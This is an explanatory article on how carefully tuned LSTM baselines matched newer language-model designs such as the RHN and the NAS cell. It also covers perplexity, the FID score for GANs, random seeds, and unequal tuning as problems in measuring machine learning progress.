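# Tuned baselines that matched newer methods in language modelling and GAN research, and what they show about measuring progress

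## What a baseline is and how progress is scored

In machine learning research, a baseline is an older or simpler method against which researchers compare a new one. They usually argue for the new method by showing that it scores better than the baseline on a standard task. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), an analysis of what such tests can justify, the case for a new algorithm rests largely on its beating the best existing score.

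A new method's lead over a baseline means less if the baseline was poorly tuned. From 2017 onward, several groups tuned older methods as carefully as the newer ones had been and found that much or all of the reported improvement disappeared. The best-known cases concern language models, which predict text, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images. In 2025 and 2026, similar disputes arose over the algorithms that train large language models and over reinforcement learning.

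The standard task is usually a benchmark, meaning a fixed data set with an agreed scoring method. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises the method as splitting the data into a training part and a test part, allowing anything on the training part, and letting people compete to rank highest on the test part. The practice dates from the late 1950s and became popular in the late 1980s.

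Papers usually report such comparisons in a table. A typical one appears in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017). It lists scores on the Penn Treebank, a small corpus of English text, in perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better. Nine of its nineteen rows are copied from other groups' papers, and the other ten come from the paper's own experiments. The copied scores include 78.4 for a large LSTM (long short-term memory, a network design from 1997), published in 2014, and 65.4 for a newer design, the recurrent highway network, from 2016. These two scores come from different groups, which used different code and put in different amounts of effort, so the table's appearance of steady progress over two years could be misleading.

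### Tuning, data splits and chance

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, until its predictions fit the data. The large LSTM of 2014 had 24 million parameters. Hyperparameters are settings that someone chooses before training begins, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and the dropout rate, the share of the network's units that training switches off at random. Dropout is a form of regularisation, the general name for techniques that keep a model from memorising its training data.

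No formula gives the best hyperparameters, so researchers tune them by training the model many times with different settings and keeping the settings that score best. The tuning budget is the number of runs, or the amount of computation, available for this. Testing every combination of five values for each of six hyperparameters would take 5⁶ = 15,625 runs. Melis and colleagues put the figure for such a grid at nearly 8,000 because they calculated 6⁵ by mistake. They instead used an automatic tuner that chose new settings based on earlier results, which still took about 1,500 trials for one model.

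Researchers run those trials on a third portion of the data, the validation data, which is separate from the training and test data. A model may have memorised its training data, so a good score there proves little, and a researcher who tries hundreds of settings on the test data will end up choosing the one that happens to suit it. In their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), who call the validation data the "development set", warn that this amounts to accidentally tuning on the test set. They advise running the finished model on the test set once or at most a few times. Enwik8, a benchmark of 100 million characters, is usually divided into 90 million for training and 5 million each for validation and test.

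Results also vary by chance. Training starts from random parameter values and uses more random numbers as it proceeds. The random seed determines all of them, so the same settings give different results with different seeds. Melis and colleagues retrained their best Penn Treebank models with several seeds and found variation equivalent to about 0.4 points of perplexity. They found nearly as much variation when they kept the seed fixed, because the hardware does not always do arithmetic in the same order. They concluded that a gap of 1.0 points between two models trained in their way is statistically robust, which leaves many smaller published gaps in doubt.

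Anyone who picks the seeds after seeing the results can produce a false improvement. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025), a study of training methods that protect the privacy of the data, calls this seed hacking and simulates it. The "new method" and the baseline draw their scores from the same 500 runs, so there is no real difference between them, but the "new method" gets hand-picked seeds and the baseline gets three random ones. If the seeds for both were chosen at random, a test at the 5 percent level would still find a significant difference in about 50 of 1,000 such comparisons.

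Unequal tuning is a more common problem than seed hacking, and unlike seed hacking, it doesn't require bad faith or carelessness. Suppose a group tunes its new method over 200 runs and reaches a perplexity of 60. For the baseline, the group copies a score of 65 from an older paper whose authors tried a dozen settings by hand. The new method is ahead by 5 points. It may be better, but it also had 188 more chances to find good settings, and the two scores don't show how much each factor contributed. The group can find out by tuning the baseline over 200 runs as well. If the baseline then reaches 61, tuning accounts for 4 of the 5 points and the method for at most 1.

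People who develop a method adjust it for months and tune the baseline in whatever time is left. Melis and colleagues call this heavier tuning of new methods nearly unavoidable. The imbalance is also easy to miss because, as *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) points out, a poor baseline doesn't affect the new method's own result. The score of 60 is still correct, but the conclusion may change from "the baseline is better" to "the new method is better".

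Uneven tuning can reverse the ranking of models, which is otherwise the most reliable part of benchmarking. The Max Planck essay reports that absolute scores seldom carry over from one data set to another, but rankings often do. For example, popular image classifiers come out in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, as on the far larger ImageNet. The essay therefore treats rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. But stable rankings among established models give little reason to trust a comparison between a months-old method and a baseline score copied from an earlier paper.

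### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its score depends on how much probability it gave to the words that actually came. For a test text of N words, perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1,\dots,w_N)^{-1/N} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

The exponent is the average loss per word, measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. An average loss of 4.06 nats per word gives a perplexity of e^4.06, or about 58, close to the best Penn Treebank results of 2017. This means the model's prediction of each word is, on average, roughly as uncertain as a choice among 58 equally likely words.

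Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. Another model gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. It assigns the text "red red red red blue" a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, so its perplexity is 0.04096^(−1/5), or about 1.89. On newspaper text, they report perplexities of 962 for a model that uses no context, 170 for one that uses the previous word and 109 for one that uses the previous two.

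Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so small differences in loss look larger in perplexity. A drop from 59 to 58 corresponds to only 0.017 nats per word. Two perplexities are comparable only if both models use the same vocabulary. Lower perplexity usually accompanies better speech recognition or translation but does not guarantee it. For models that predict text one character at a time, researchers report bits per character, which is the average loss per character calculated with base-2 logarithms. Good models scored around 1.3 on Enwik8 in 2017.

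### GANs and the Fréchet Inception Distance

A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and outputs the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two kinds better and the generator to make the discriminator err more often. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. In theory, training settles when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator can do no better than output one half for every image. In practice, it often fails to settle, or the generator produces only a few kinds of image. The many GAN variants of the period differed mainly in the loss functions used to train the two networks.

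Perplexity has no direct counterpart for a GAN, because it requires the probability that the model assigns to the test data. A generator g only runs forwards, from random numbers z to an image x. If it were invertible, one could run it backwards and obtain the probability density of any photograph from the change-of-variables formula

$$p_x(x) = p_z\left(g^{-1}(x)\right)\left|\det \frac{\partial g^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

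Some image models accept restrictions on their design so that they can compute the probability of an image. Goodfellow explains that GANs were meant to avoid these restrictions, but as a result a GAN produces samples without giving their probabilities. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) therefore point out in *Are GANs Created Equal?* that the usual log-likelihood on a test set can't be computed for GANs. It can be approximated, but only with strong assumptions about the data. Even an exact figure would be an uncertain guide, since a model can have a good likelihood and still produce bad images.

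For a time researchers compared samples by eye. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images. They feed the real images through Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and record the activity of a late layer, which describes each image by 2,048 numbers, or features. They do the same with 50,000 generated images. Each collection is then a cloud of points, which they summarise by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, as though it were a Gaussian distribution. With r for real and g for generated, the distance is

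$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the averages, that is, whether the generated images have the same typical features as the real ones. The second compares the spread: how much each feature varies, and which features vary together. With a single feature the formula shrinks to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², σ being the standard deviation. Means of 5 and 3 with standard deviations of 2 and 1 would give 4 + 1 = 5. Lower is better, and two collections with the same mean and covariance score zero.

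Both kinds of difference occur in practice. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) breaks down the FID of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was 14.6 against a standard set of photographs, by direction in feature space. The direction that contributed most, 24 percent of the total, was a shift in the average, with the generated pictures tending towards simple scenes with one subject. Along another direction, a mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting, the averages matched but the generated pictures had only 0.56 times the variance of the photographs. FID remains the usual score for image generators, and Lee and Kim argue that it effectively defines progress in the field. They also list cases where individual images improved but FID got worse.

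### What a disputed comparison can be about

"Reproducible" has several meanings. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) found it often unclear which one a paper intended, and sorted the research into eight topic areas. A claimed improvement over a baseline raises three questions that need separate answers, and the well-known cases tend to mix them.

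Other people can check whether the reported number is reproducible by training with the published code and settings and new random seeds. In the example above, they would get a perplexity of about 60, and the claim would pass without any check of the baseline.

Finding out whether the new method is better at equal effort takes a fresh experiment in which both methods get the same tuning budget, and "equal" has to be defined. Lucic and colleagues list the network architecture, hyperparameters, seed, data set and budget as factors that can change a score while the method stays the same. Even an equal number of runs favours a method with fewer hyperparameters, because there is less to search. Lucic and colleagues accept that as fair because anyone using the methods faces the same search. In the example, the result was 60 against 61, right at the edge of what Melis and colleagues would count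 as a real difference.

New methods often combine several changes, such as a new kind of layer, a different dropout scheme and longer training, so a better score doesn't show which change caused the gain. The usual check is an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds one component at a time. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain that authors too often propose many changes without an ablation, when sometimes a single change produced the whole gain. One of their examples is the study by Melis and colleagues, in which better tuning explained gains that earlier papers had credited to new architectures. They also note that ablation can require too much computation, and that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding why a method works.

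Whether a result reproduces, whether the method beats a well-tuned baseline, and what causes its lead are separate questions. A method that combines several changes may reproduce exactly and beat a well-tuned baseline, yet owe its whole lead to its dropout scheme, which the baseline could easily have used too. Or an outside group may get scores two points worse than the published ones for both methods, so that neither score reproduces but their ranking stays the same.

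## The 2017 study in which tuned LSTMs beat newer language models

In 2017, Melis and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Oxford applied the same automatic tuning to three language model designs, and the LSTM beat the two newer ones on the Penn Treebank. Its test perplexity was 58.3 (lower is better), compared with 59.7 for a design found by neural architecture search (NAS), in which one neural network designs another, and 62.2 for a recurrent highway network (RHN). Before this study, the NAS design had reached 64.0 and an RHN 65.4. The best earlier LSTM in the study's table, a 2016 network by Inan, Khosravi and Socher, had reached only 69.0 with 28 million parameters, about as many as the RHN.

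The first version of Melis and colleagues' paper retuned only the LSTM and the RHN. They added the NAS design in the revised version, which they presented as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018.

### The LSTM, the RHN and the NAS cell

All three designs are recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a state, a list of numbers, from each word to the next. At every word, the simplest recurrent network multiplies the state by a matrix and applies a squashing function. The training signal travels the same path backwards, and over thirty or so words it tends to shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM in 1997 to avoid this. It has a second state, the cell state c, which changes mainly by addition.

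At word t, an LSTM layer takes its input x and its own previous output h and computes four lists of numbers:

$$\begin{aligned} i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\ f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\ o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\ j_t &= \tanh(W_j x_t + U_j h_{t-1} + b_j) \end{aligned}$$

The matrices W and U and the offsets b are the parameters that training adjusts. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The layer then updates its cell state and its output, with ⊙ meaning multiplication entry by entry:

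$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot j_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate f controls how much of the old cell state the layer keeps, the input gate i controls how much of the candidate j it adds, and the output gate o controls how much of the new cell state it outputs. Where f is 1 and i is 0, a stored value carries over to the next word unchanged.

The LSTM update does not limit how large the cell state c can grow. In their main experiments, Melis and colleagues therefore replaced the input gate i with min(1 − f, i), where f is the forget gate, which keeps every entry of c between −1 and 1. With a stored value of 0.8, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of 1, the ordinary update gives 0.72 + 0.5 = 1.22. The capped update reduces the input gate to 0.1 and gives 0.82. This change affects how far the paper's conclusion about "standard" LSTMs holds.

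The RHN came from the idea that the network should do more work between one word and the next. Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Highway Networks*, passed the state through several layers at each word. Layer l computes

$$s_l = g_l \odot u_l + (1 - g_l) \odot s_{l-1}$$

where the candidate u and the gate g both depend on the state from the layer below, and only the first layer also receives the new word. The top layer's result becomes the starting state at the next word. An LSTM can have several layers too, but each of them passes its own state to itself at the next word, so each state changes only once per word. The RHN has a single state that goes through every layer. Zilly and colleagues report that going from one layer to ten, with the same number of parameters, lowered perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 90.6 to 65.4.

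Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, automated the design of the cell, the part of the network that updates the state at each word. A second network, the controller, proposes a cell, and a language model with that cell trains on the Penn Treebank. The controller then receives a reward of c/(validation perplexity)², where c is a constant, usually 80. Over many rounds, it shifts towards the kinds of cell that give lower perplexity. Zoph and Le took the cell with the lowest validation perplexity and ran a grid search over its learning rate, weight initialisation and dropout rates, so their cell had gone through two rounds of selection on the same corpus before anyone compared it with an LSTM. The cell runs once per word, whereas the RHN runs ten times, and Zoph and Le report that theirs was more than twice as fast.

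### Dropout and shared embeddings

The Penn Treebank is tiny, with 929,000 words for training, 73,000 for validation and 82,000 for testing, according to NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, an online record of results. The standard version is all in lower case, with punctuation removed and every number replaced by the same symbol. It keeps the 10,000 most frequent words and replaces all others with one placeholder. A network with 24 million parameters has about 26 for each training word and can easily memorise the text, so a good score depends heavily on regularisation.

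Dropout is awkward in a recurrent network. If training erased a fresh 20 percent of the state at every word, the chance that a given entry survived 35 words would be 0.8³⁵, or about 1 in 2,500, and the network would retain very little information. Early recurrent language models therefore applied dropout only to the connections between layers. Variational dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, randomly chooses which entries to drop once per sequence, so the same entries are zero at every word and the rest keep their contents. In the same year, Semeniuta, Severyn and Barth proposed recurrent dropout, which drops entries of the update j and leaves the stored cell state alone.

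Shared embeddings save parameters. An embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a word inside the network. A language model needs embeddings at the input, to turn each word into numbers, and again at the output, where it compares its final state h with the embedding e of every word in the vocabulary:

$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(e_w \cdot h + b_w)}{\sum_v \exp(e_v \cdot h + b_v)}$$

With 10,000 words and 500 numbers per word, each table of embeddings takes 5 million parameters. Using one table for both input and output frees 5 million for the rest of the network, and each word's entry learns from both uses. Zoph and Le's cell scored 67.9 with separate tables and 32 million parameters, and 64.0 with a shared table and 25 million. That 3.9-point improvement is slightly larger than the lead of almost 3.6 that they reported for their best model over earlier work.

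Sharing embeddings and variational dropout both work with any recurrent cell. The large LSTM of 2014, which scored 78.4, used neither. Inan, Khosravi and Socher's LSTM used both, and it closed most of the gap between the 2014 model and the newer designs before Melis and colleagues tuned anything.

### How the study equalised the comparison

Melis and colleagues compared models on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 with equal numbers of parameters, either 10 million or 24 million. They took the idea from Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), who had found that recurrent designs of equal size have nearly the same capacity. Matching the number of units instead would have been misleading, because an LSTM unit has more parameters than a simpler one.

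Melis and colleagues chose the two sizes to match the medium and large LSTMs of 2014, but they seem to have got those sizes wrong. *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models*, a list of published scores, gives 20 and 66 million parameters. The higher figures fit the design, because the large network's two layers of 1,500 units take 36 million weights, and its separate input and output embeddings for 10,000 words add another 30 million. The error makes the old LSTMs look more efficient than they were, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the retuned models, which all had the same parameter budget. Melis and colleagues' one-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters scored 59.6, almost 19 points better than the large 2014 LSTM, which was more than six times its size.

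Within the parameter budget, the tuner could vary the split between the embeddings and the recurrent cells. It could also add a down-projection, a matrix that shortens the network's final state before it is compared with the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a layer of 1,000 units needs 10 million output weights, the entire smaller budget. Shortening the state to 300 numbers reduces this to 3.3 million, including the extra matrix. The down-projection lowered perplexity by about 2 to 5 points for some of the shallower LSTMs on the Penn Treebank, and by 10 to 18 points for the same models on WikiText-2, which has a larger vocabulary. A researcher who fixed the layer sizes by hand could easily have missed this improvement.

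The tuner searched over six hyperparameters: the learning rate, the weight decay, the share of parameters in the input embeddings, and separate dropout rates for the input, the recurrent state and the output. LSTMs with several layers had a seventh, the dropout rate between layers. Other choices were the same for all designs, including the optimizer, a version of Adam without momentum. The tuning itself ran on Google Vizier, an internal Google service. After each batch of runs, a tuner of this kind fits a statistical model that predicts the validation loss y for settings x that nobody has tried, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks settings with a high expected improvement over the best loss so far:

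$$\text{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; y_{\text{best}} - y(x))\right]$$

Settings score well on this measure if the model predicts a low loss for them, or if the prediction is so uncertain that a low loss is still quite possible.

Melis and colleagues tuned each design until its results seemed to have stopped improving, rather than for a fixed number of runs. This took about 1,500 runs for a four-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters. The full five-value grid would have taken 15,625 runs, about ten times as many, and given worse results. When they varied that LSTM's settings within 15 to 25 percent of the full range around the best values, most combinations came within 3.0 points of the best perplexity, but scores worsened quickly outside that region. The grid is just fine enough to land in it. A careful grid search could therefore still have ended up 3 points worse than the LSTM's best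 perplexity, and 3 points is most of the gap between the retuned LSTM and the retuned RHN.

### Results on the three corpora

On the Penn Treebank every design improved, and the LSTM improved by far the most.

| Design | Published test perplexity (parameters) | Retuned, 24 million parameters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 | 3.2 |
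| NAS cell | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The published score for the NAS cell with 54 million parameters was 62.4, so the retuned version did better with less than half the parameters. The RHN also beat its published score at a smaller size, scoring 63.5 with 10 million parameters. The LSTM scores in the table are for the basic design from 1997. The 69.0 already includes the improvements to dropout and embeddings, and the remaining 10.7 points came from tuning and from set-up details such as the down-projection and the capped gate.

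Depth made little difference to the LSTM. With 24 million parameters, Melis and colleagues got perplexities of 59.5 with one layer, 59.6 with two and 58.3 with four. Zilly and colleagues had explained the RHN's success by saying that a network needs several steps of processing between words. The one-layer result is hard to reconcile with that explanation, because a one-layer LSTM has only one such step and still beat a five-layer RHN by 2.7 points.

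WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia text about twice the size of the Penn Treebank, with much lighter preprocessing. According to Melis and colleagues, earlier papers had reused settings tuned on the Penn Treebank. They tried both those settings and settings tuned on WikiText-2 itself. A one-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters scored 76.3 with the Penn Treebank settings and 65.9 with the WikiText-2 settings. This is the paper's cleanest measurement of the effect of tuning, because the design, corpus and parameter budget were the same in both cases. The best earlier score without special techniques at test time was 87.7, so the LSTM was 11 points ahead even with the Penn Treebank settings. The RHN, tuned on WikiText-2, reached 75.6, which was nearly 10 points behind the LSTM tuned on the same corpus and about level with the LSTM that used the Penn Treebank settings.

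The LSTM's lead disappeared on Enwik8, where the models predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. The LSTM and the RHN both scored 1.31 bits per character with 27 million parameters and 1.30 with 46 million. Neither matched the 1.27 that Zilly and colleagues had reported for an RHN with 46 million parameters, which remained the best score of its kind. Melis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that they trained for only 14 passes through the data, about a tenth as long as Zilly and colleagues. That is plausible, but they did not train an LSTM for as long as the published RHN, so their Enwik8 results show little about how the two designs compare after full training.

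### How large a gap has to be

These scores are so close that some of the differences could be chance. When Melis and colleagues reran their best models, the scores varied by about 0.4 points on the Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2. Some variation remains even with a fixed random seed, because computers round numbers and the rounded result can depend on the order of operations. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, because the 1 is too small to register, and 1 if it subtracts first. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in an order that can differ between runs, and the tiny discrepancies grow over a long training run.

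Trying 1,500 settings and keeping the best one also favours lucky runs. If all the settings were equally good, the best of 1,500 runs would typically be more than three standard deviations better than the average. Melis and colleagues could use the reruns to check for this. The winning runs' validation perplexities were about one standard deviation lower than the average of their reruns. The tuner had therefore picked somewhat lucky runs, but most of their advantage was real.

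The choice of corpus also adds uncertainty, since a different sample of newspaper text would give a somewhat different score. Researchers usually estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets at random from the old one. But the bootstrap assumes that the items are independent, and words in running text depend on one another. Melis and colleagues instead measured how much the difference between validation and test scores varied from model to model, and estimated that the choice of corpus contributes 0.12 to 0.3 points of uncertainty.

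Their threshold of 1.0 points for a robust difference adds a small margin to the 0.8 they get by summing their largest estimates, 0.5 for reruns and 0.3 for the choice of text. It is more a sensible rule of thumb than a significance test, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the tuner stopped before finding the best settings for one of the designs. They also found that small choices in evaluation affected scores about as much as a change of seed. Running the test in large batches made word-level scores 0.3 worse, and averaging over many random dropout patterns would have made them about 0.4 better but required a thousand times as much computation. Scores copied from other papers may differ in such choices without anyone noticing.

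On the Penn Treebank, the LSTM's 3.9-point lead over the RHN easily meets this standard, but its 1.4-point lead over the NAS cell only just does.

### Did the set-up favour the LSTM?

The LSTM's 1.4-point lead over the NAS cell comes from comparing a four-layer LSTM with a one-layer NAS cell. Melis and colleagues tried the LSTM with one, two and four layers on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, but tried the NAS cell with only one. With one layer each, the scores are 59.5 and 59.7, which is a tie. A four-layer NAS cell may or may not have gained a point, as the LSTM did. The experiment does show that the NAS cell had no advantage over a well-tuned LSTM of the same size and depth, which is enough to undo the original claim that the search had found a better cell.

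Melis and colleagues also tested variants of their best LSTM and RHN on the Penn Treebank, changing one feature at a time. The results complicate the comparison between the two. The scores below are for a four-layer LSTM and a five-layer RHN, each with 24 million parameters.

| Variant | LSTM | RHN |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 58.3 | 62.2 |
| Separate input and output embeddings | 63.2 | 64.6 |
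| No variational dropout | 64.5 | 71.7 |
| Recurrent instead of variational dropout | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary gates, without the cap | 61.3 | – |
| Input gate fixed at 1 − f | 58.0 | – |

With recurrent dropout, the RHN leads instead, by 1.9 points. The main experiments used variational dropout for both designs, which happened to suit the four-layer LSTM much better. It is fairer to give each design the dropout method that suits it better, and the LSTM's lead then falls from 3.9 points to 2.7, which is still well above 1.0.

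The capped input gate matters about as much. Without it, the four-layer LSTM scored 61.3, 3 points worse and no better than the best RHN. Melis and colleagues write that LSTMs are insensitive to changes in the gates, but this difference exceeds their own threshold of 1.0. They do add that deep LSTMs seem to benefit from a bounded cell state. Taken alone, this result suggests that the winning model was not quite the "standard" LSTM of the paper's abstract. But a one-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters scored 59.6 with the cap and 58.9 without it. So an ordinary LSTM less than half the size of the best RHN beat it by 2.1 points, and the conclusion about the RHN holds without the cap. The ordinary LSTM's lead of 0.8 over the NAS cell, which scored 59.7, is within the noise.

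The RHN had other disadvantages. Its best published results came from ten layers, but Melis and colleagues tested it with five. For each parameter budget, they tuned one RHN and three LSTMs, and the headline figure is for the best LSTM. On Enwik8, Zilly and colleagues reported 1.31 bits per character for a five-layer RHN and 1.30 for a ten-layer one of about the same size, which suggests that the extra layers would not have helped much. But several differences of a few tenths of a point could add up, and nobody ran the ten-layer version through the tuner.

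Melis and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may somehow favour LSTMs, but they think it more likely that the RHN improved less because Zilly and colleagues had already tuned it more thoroughly. This is a reasonable explanation for why the RHN improved by 3.2 points and the LSTM by 10.7, but it doesn't explain the final order. If the tuner found the best settings for both designs, earlier tuning has no effect on the final scores, and the remaining difference must come from the designs or the set-up. The NAS cell also fits their explanation slightly awkwardly, because retuning improved it by 4.3 points, more than the RHN, even though it had already gone through an automated search and a grid search on the same corpus.

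That same improvement is some evidence against a strong bias in the set-up, since a cell that Melis and colleagues had no part in designing did very well under it. Another group also got a low score from an LSTM that year, reaching 57.3 with the AWD-LSTM, a plain LSTM with different regularisation, so the LSTM's low score was not peculiar to one set-up. The case against the RHN would be stronger if the designs differed in fewer respects. The RHN differs from the LSTM in its gates, its number of states and the path between words, and the gap of 2.7 points can't be assigned to any one of these. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015) had earlier compared the ordinary LSTM with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music. Each variant had a single change and its own random search for hyperparameters, so any difference in score had only one likely cause.

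The retuned scores did not immediately replace the old ones in the literature. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) presented a way of searching for cells that needed much less computation, about ten hours on a single graphics card. It reported that the resulting cell beat the earlier NAS cell by more than 6 points on the Penn Treebank and attributed the improvement to the cell's design alone. That lead was measured against the NAS cell's originally published score of 62.4. Melis and colleagues had got 59.7 from the same cell with better tuning, which would have made the lead 2.7 points smaller.

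## A second plain LSTM, and what larger data did to the result

Within weeks of the first version of Melis and colleagues' paper, a group at Salesforce Research got a slightly lower perplexity from an LSTM with an unmodified cell. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) reported perplexities of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank and 65.8 on WikiText-2 for a three-layer network called the AWD-LSTM. The published Penn Treebank scores for the newer designs were 65.4 for the RHN and 62.4 for the larger NAS cell.

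Plain LSTMs later beat other recurrent designs on larger corpora too, but the Transformer outperformed them. The Transformer, which also dates from 2017, does not use recurrence and underlies most of today's large language models.

### Weight dropping and averaged SGD

AWD-LSTM stands for "ASGD weight-dropped LSTM", after its two main additions. Weight dropping applies an existing technique, DropConnect, to the LSTM's recurrent connections. Ordinary dropout sets random entries of the previous output h to zero. DropConnect does the same to the recurrent matrices U that multiply it. For the forget gate, the recurrent term becomes

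$$(M \odot U_f)\, h_{t-1}$$

where M is a matrix of random zeros and ones. In the AWD-LSTM, half the entries of M are zero. Merity and colleagues draw M once for each training sequence, so the same connections are missing at every word. Variational dropout acts on the state instead and therefore requires changes inside the word-by-word loop. DropConnect changes the matrices before the loop starts. This allowed Merity and colleagues to use Nvidia's ready-made LSTM code, which can be many times faster than code written from scratch.

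The other addition concerns the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters w a small step at a time, in the direction that reduces the loss on a small batch of text. With a constant learning rate, the parameters eventually wander around a good solution without settling. Averaged SGD (ASGD) takes the same steps but returns the mean of the parameters from step T to the last step, K:

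$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{K-T+1}\sum_{k=T}^{K} w_k$$

If T is too early, the average includes poor parameters from the start of training. If it is too late, training needs many extra steps. Merity and colleagues let the validation data decide:

1. Train with ordinary SGD at a constant learning rate.
2. After every pass through the training data, record the validation perplexity.
3. From the sixth check or so onwards, compare each new value with the best of the previous five. If it is worse, set T to the current step.
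4. Keep taking SGD steps, and return the average of the parameters from T onwards.

The paper describes averaging as starting only after perplexity has failed to improve for several checks, so that chance does not trigger it. In the printed algorithm, a single reading above the best of the last five is enough. Training ran for 750 passes, and a second averaging run then started from the result.

The smaller regularisers deal with particular weaknesses. Training cuts the text into windows, and the training signal cannot travel back past the start of a window. With fixed windows of ten words, the same tenth of the words would always come first and never send a signal to earlier ones. The AWD-LSTM therefore varies the window length, usually around 70 words and occasionally around 35. Embedding dropout removes every occurrence of a few randomly chosen words during a training step. Two penalties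 on the last layer's output, called activation regularisation (AR) and temporal activation regularisation (TAR), discourage large values and abrupt changes:

$$\alpha\,\lVert m \odot h_t \rVert_2 + \beta\,\lVert h_t - h_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

Here m is the dropout mask, α is 2 and β is 1. The network also uses 400-dimensional embeddings, which are smaller than its 1,150-unit hidden layers.

Merity and colleagues found these settings by trial and error and expected a finer search to improve on them. They used almost the same settings for both corpora. The main change for WikiText-2 was a higher dropout rate on the word vectors (0.65 instead of 0.4), because its vocabulary is larger.

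### How much each component contributed

Merity and colleagues tested their best model with one component removed at a time. The table gives test perplexities, with the increase over the full model in brackets.

| Variant | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full AWD-LSTM | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| No second averaging run | 58.8 (1.5) | 66.0 (0.2) |
| Fixed window length | 58.9 (1.6) | 66.2 (0.4) |
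| No AR or TAR | 60.3 (3.0) | 70.1 (4.3) |
| No weight decay | 61.0 (3.7) | 68.7 (2.9) |
| No embedding dropout | 62.7 (5.4) | 68.1 (2.3) |
| Ordinary SGD instead of averaging | 63.7 (6.4) | 69.7 (3.9) |
| Embeddings as large as the hidden layers | 65.6 (8.3) | 70.7 (4.9) |
| No weight dropping | 68.9 (11.6) | 74.9 (9.1) |

On the Penn Treebank, removing weight dropping raises the AWD-LSTM's perplexity by 11.6 points, which is more than its 8.1-point lead over the published RHN. A group that built the same network without weight dropping would have got 68.9 and concluded that the RHN was 3.5 points better. If it had kept weight dropping but trained with ordinary SGD, it would have found a near tie with the 25-million-parameter NAS cell, which scored 64.0.

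These losses probably overstate each component's value, because Merity and colleagues don't report retuning the other settings. They acknowledge that stronger regularisation might have helped the variant with large embeddings, which had 43 million parameters instead of 24 million. The variant without weight dropping had no regularisation on its recurrent connections. The 11.6-point loss therefore measures the value of having some regularisation there, and is only weak evidence on whether DropConnect is better than variational dropout. Melis and colleagues used variational dropout there and came within a point of the AWD-LSTM, so the two techniques may differ little.

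### Why two studies are stronger evidence than one

The two groups reached similar scores by quite different routes.

| | Melis and colleagues | Merity and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | LSTM with a capped input gate | Ordinary LSTM |
| Recurrent regularisation | Variational dropout | DropConnect |
| Optimizer | Adam without momentum | SGD with triggered averaging |
| Tuning | Automatic, separate for each corpus | Trial and error, mostly shared settings |
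| Penn Treebank | 58.3 (24 million parameters) | 57.3 (24 million) |
| WikiText-2 | 65.9 (24 million) | 65.8 (33 million) |

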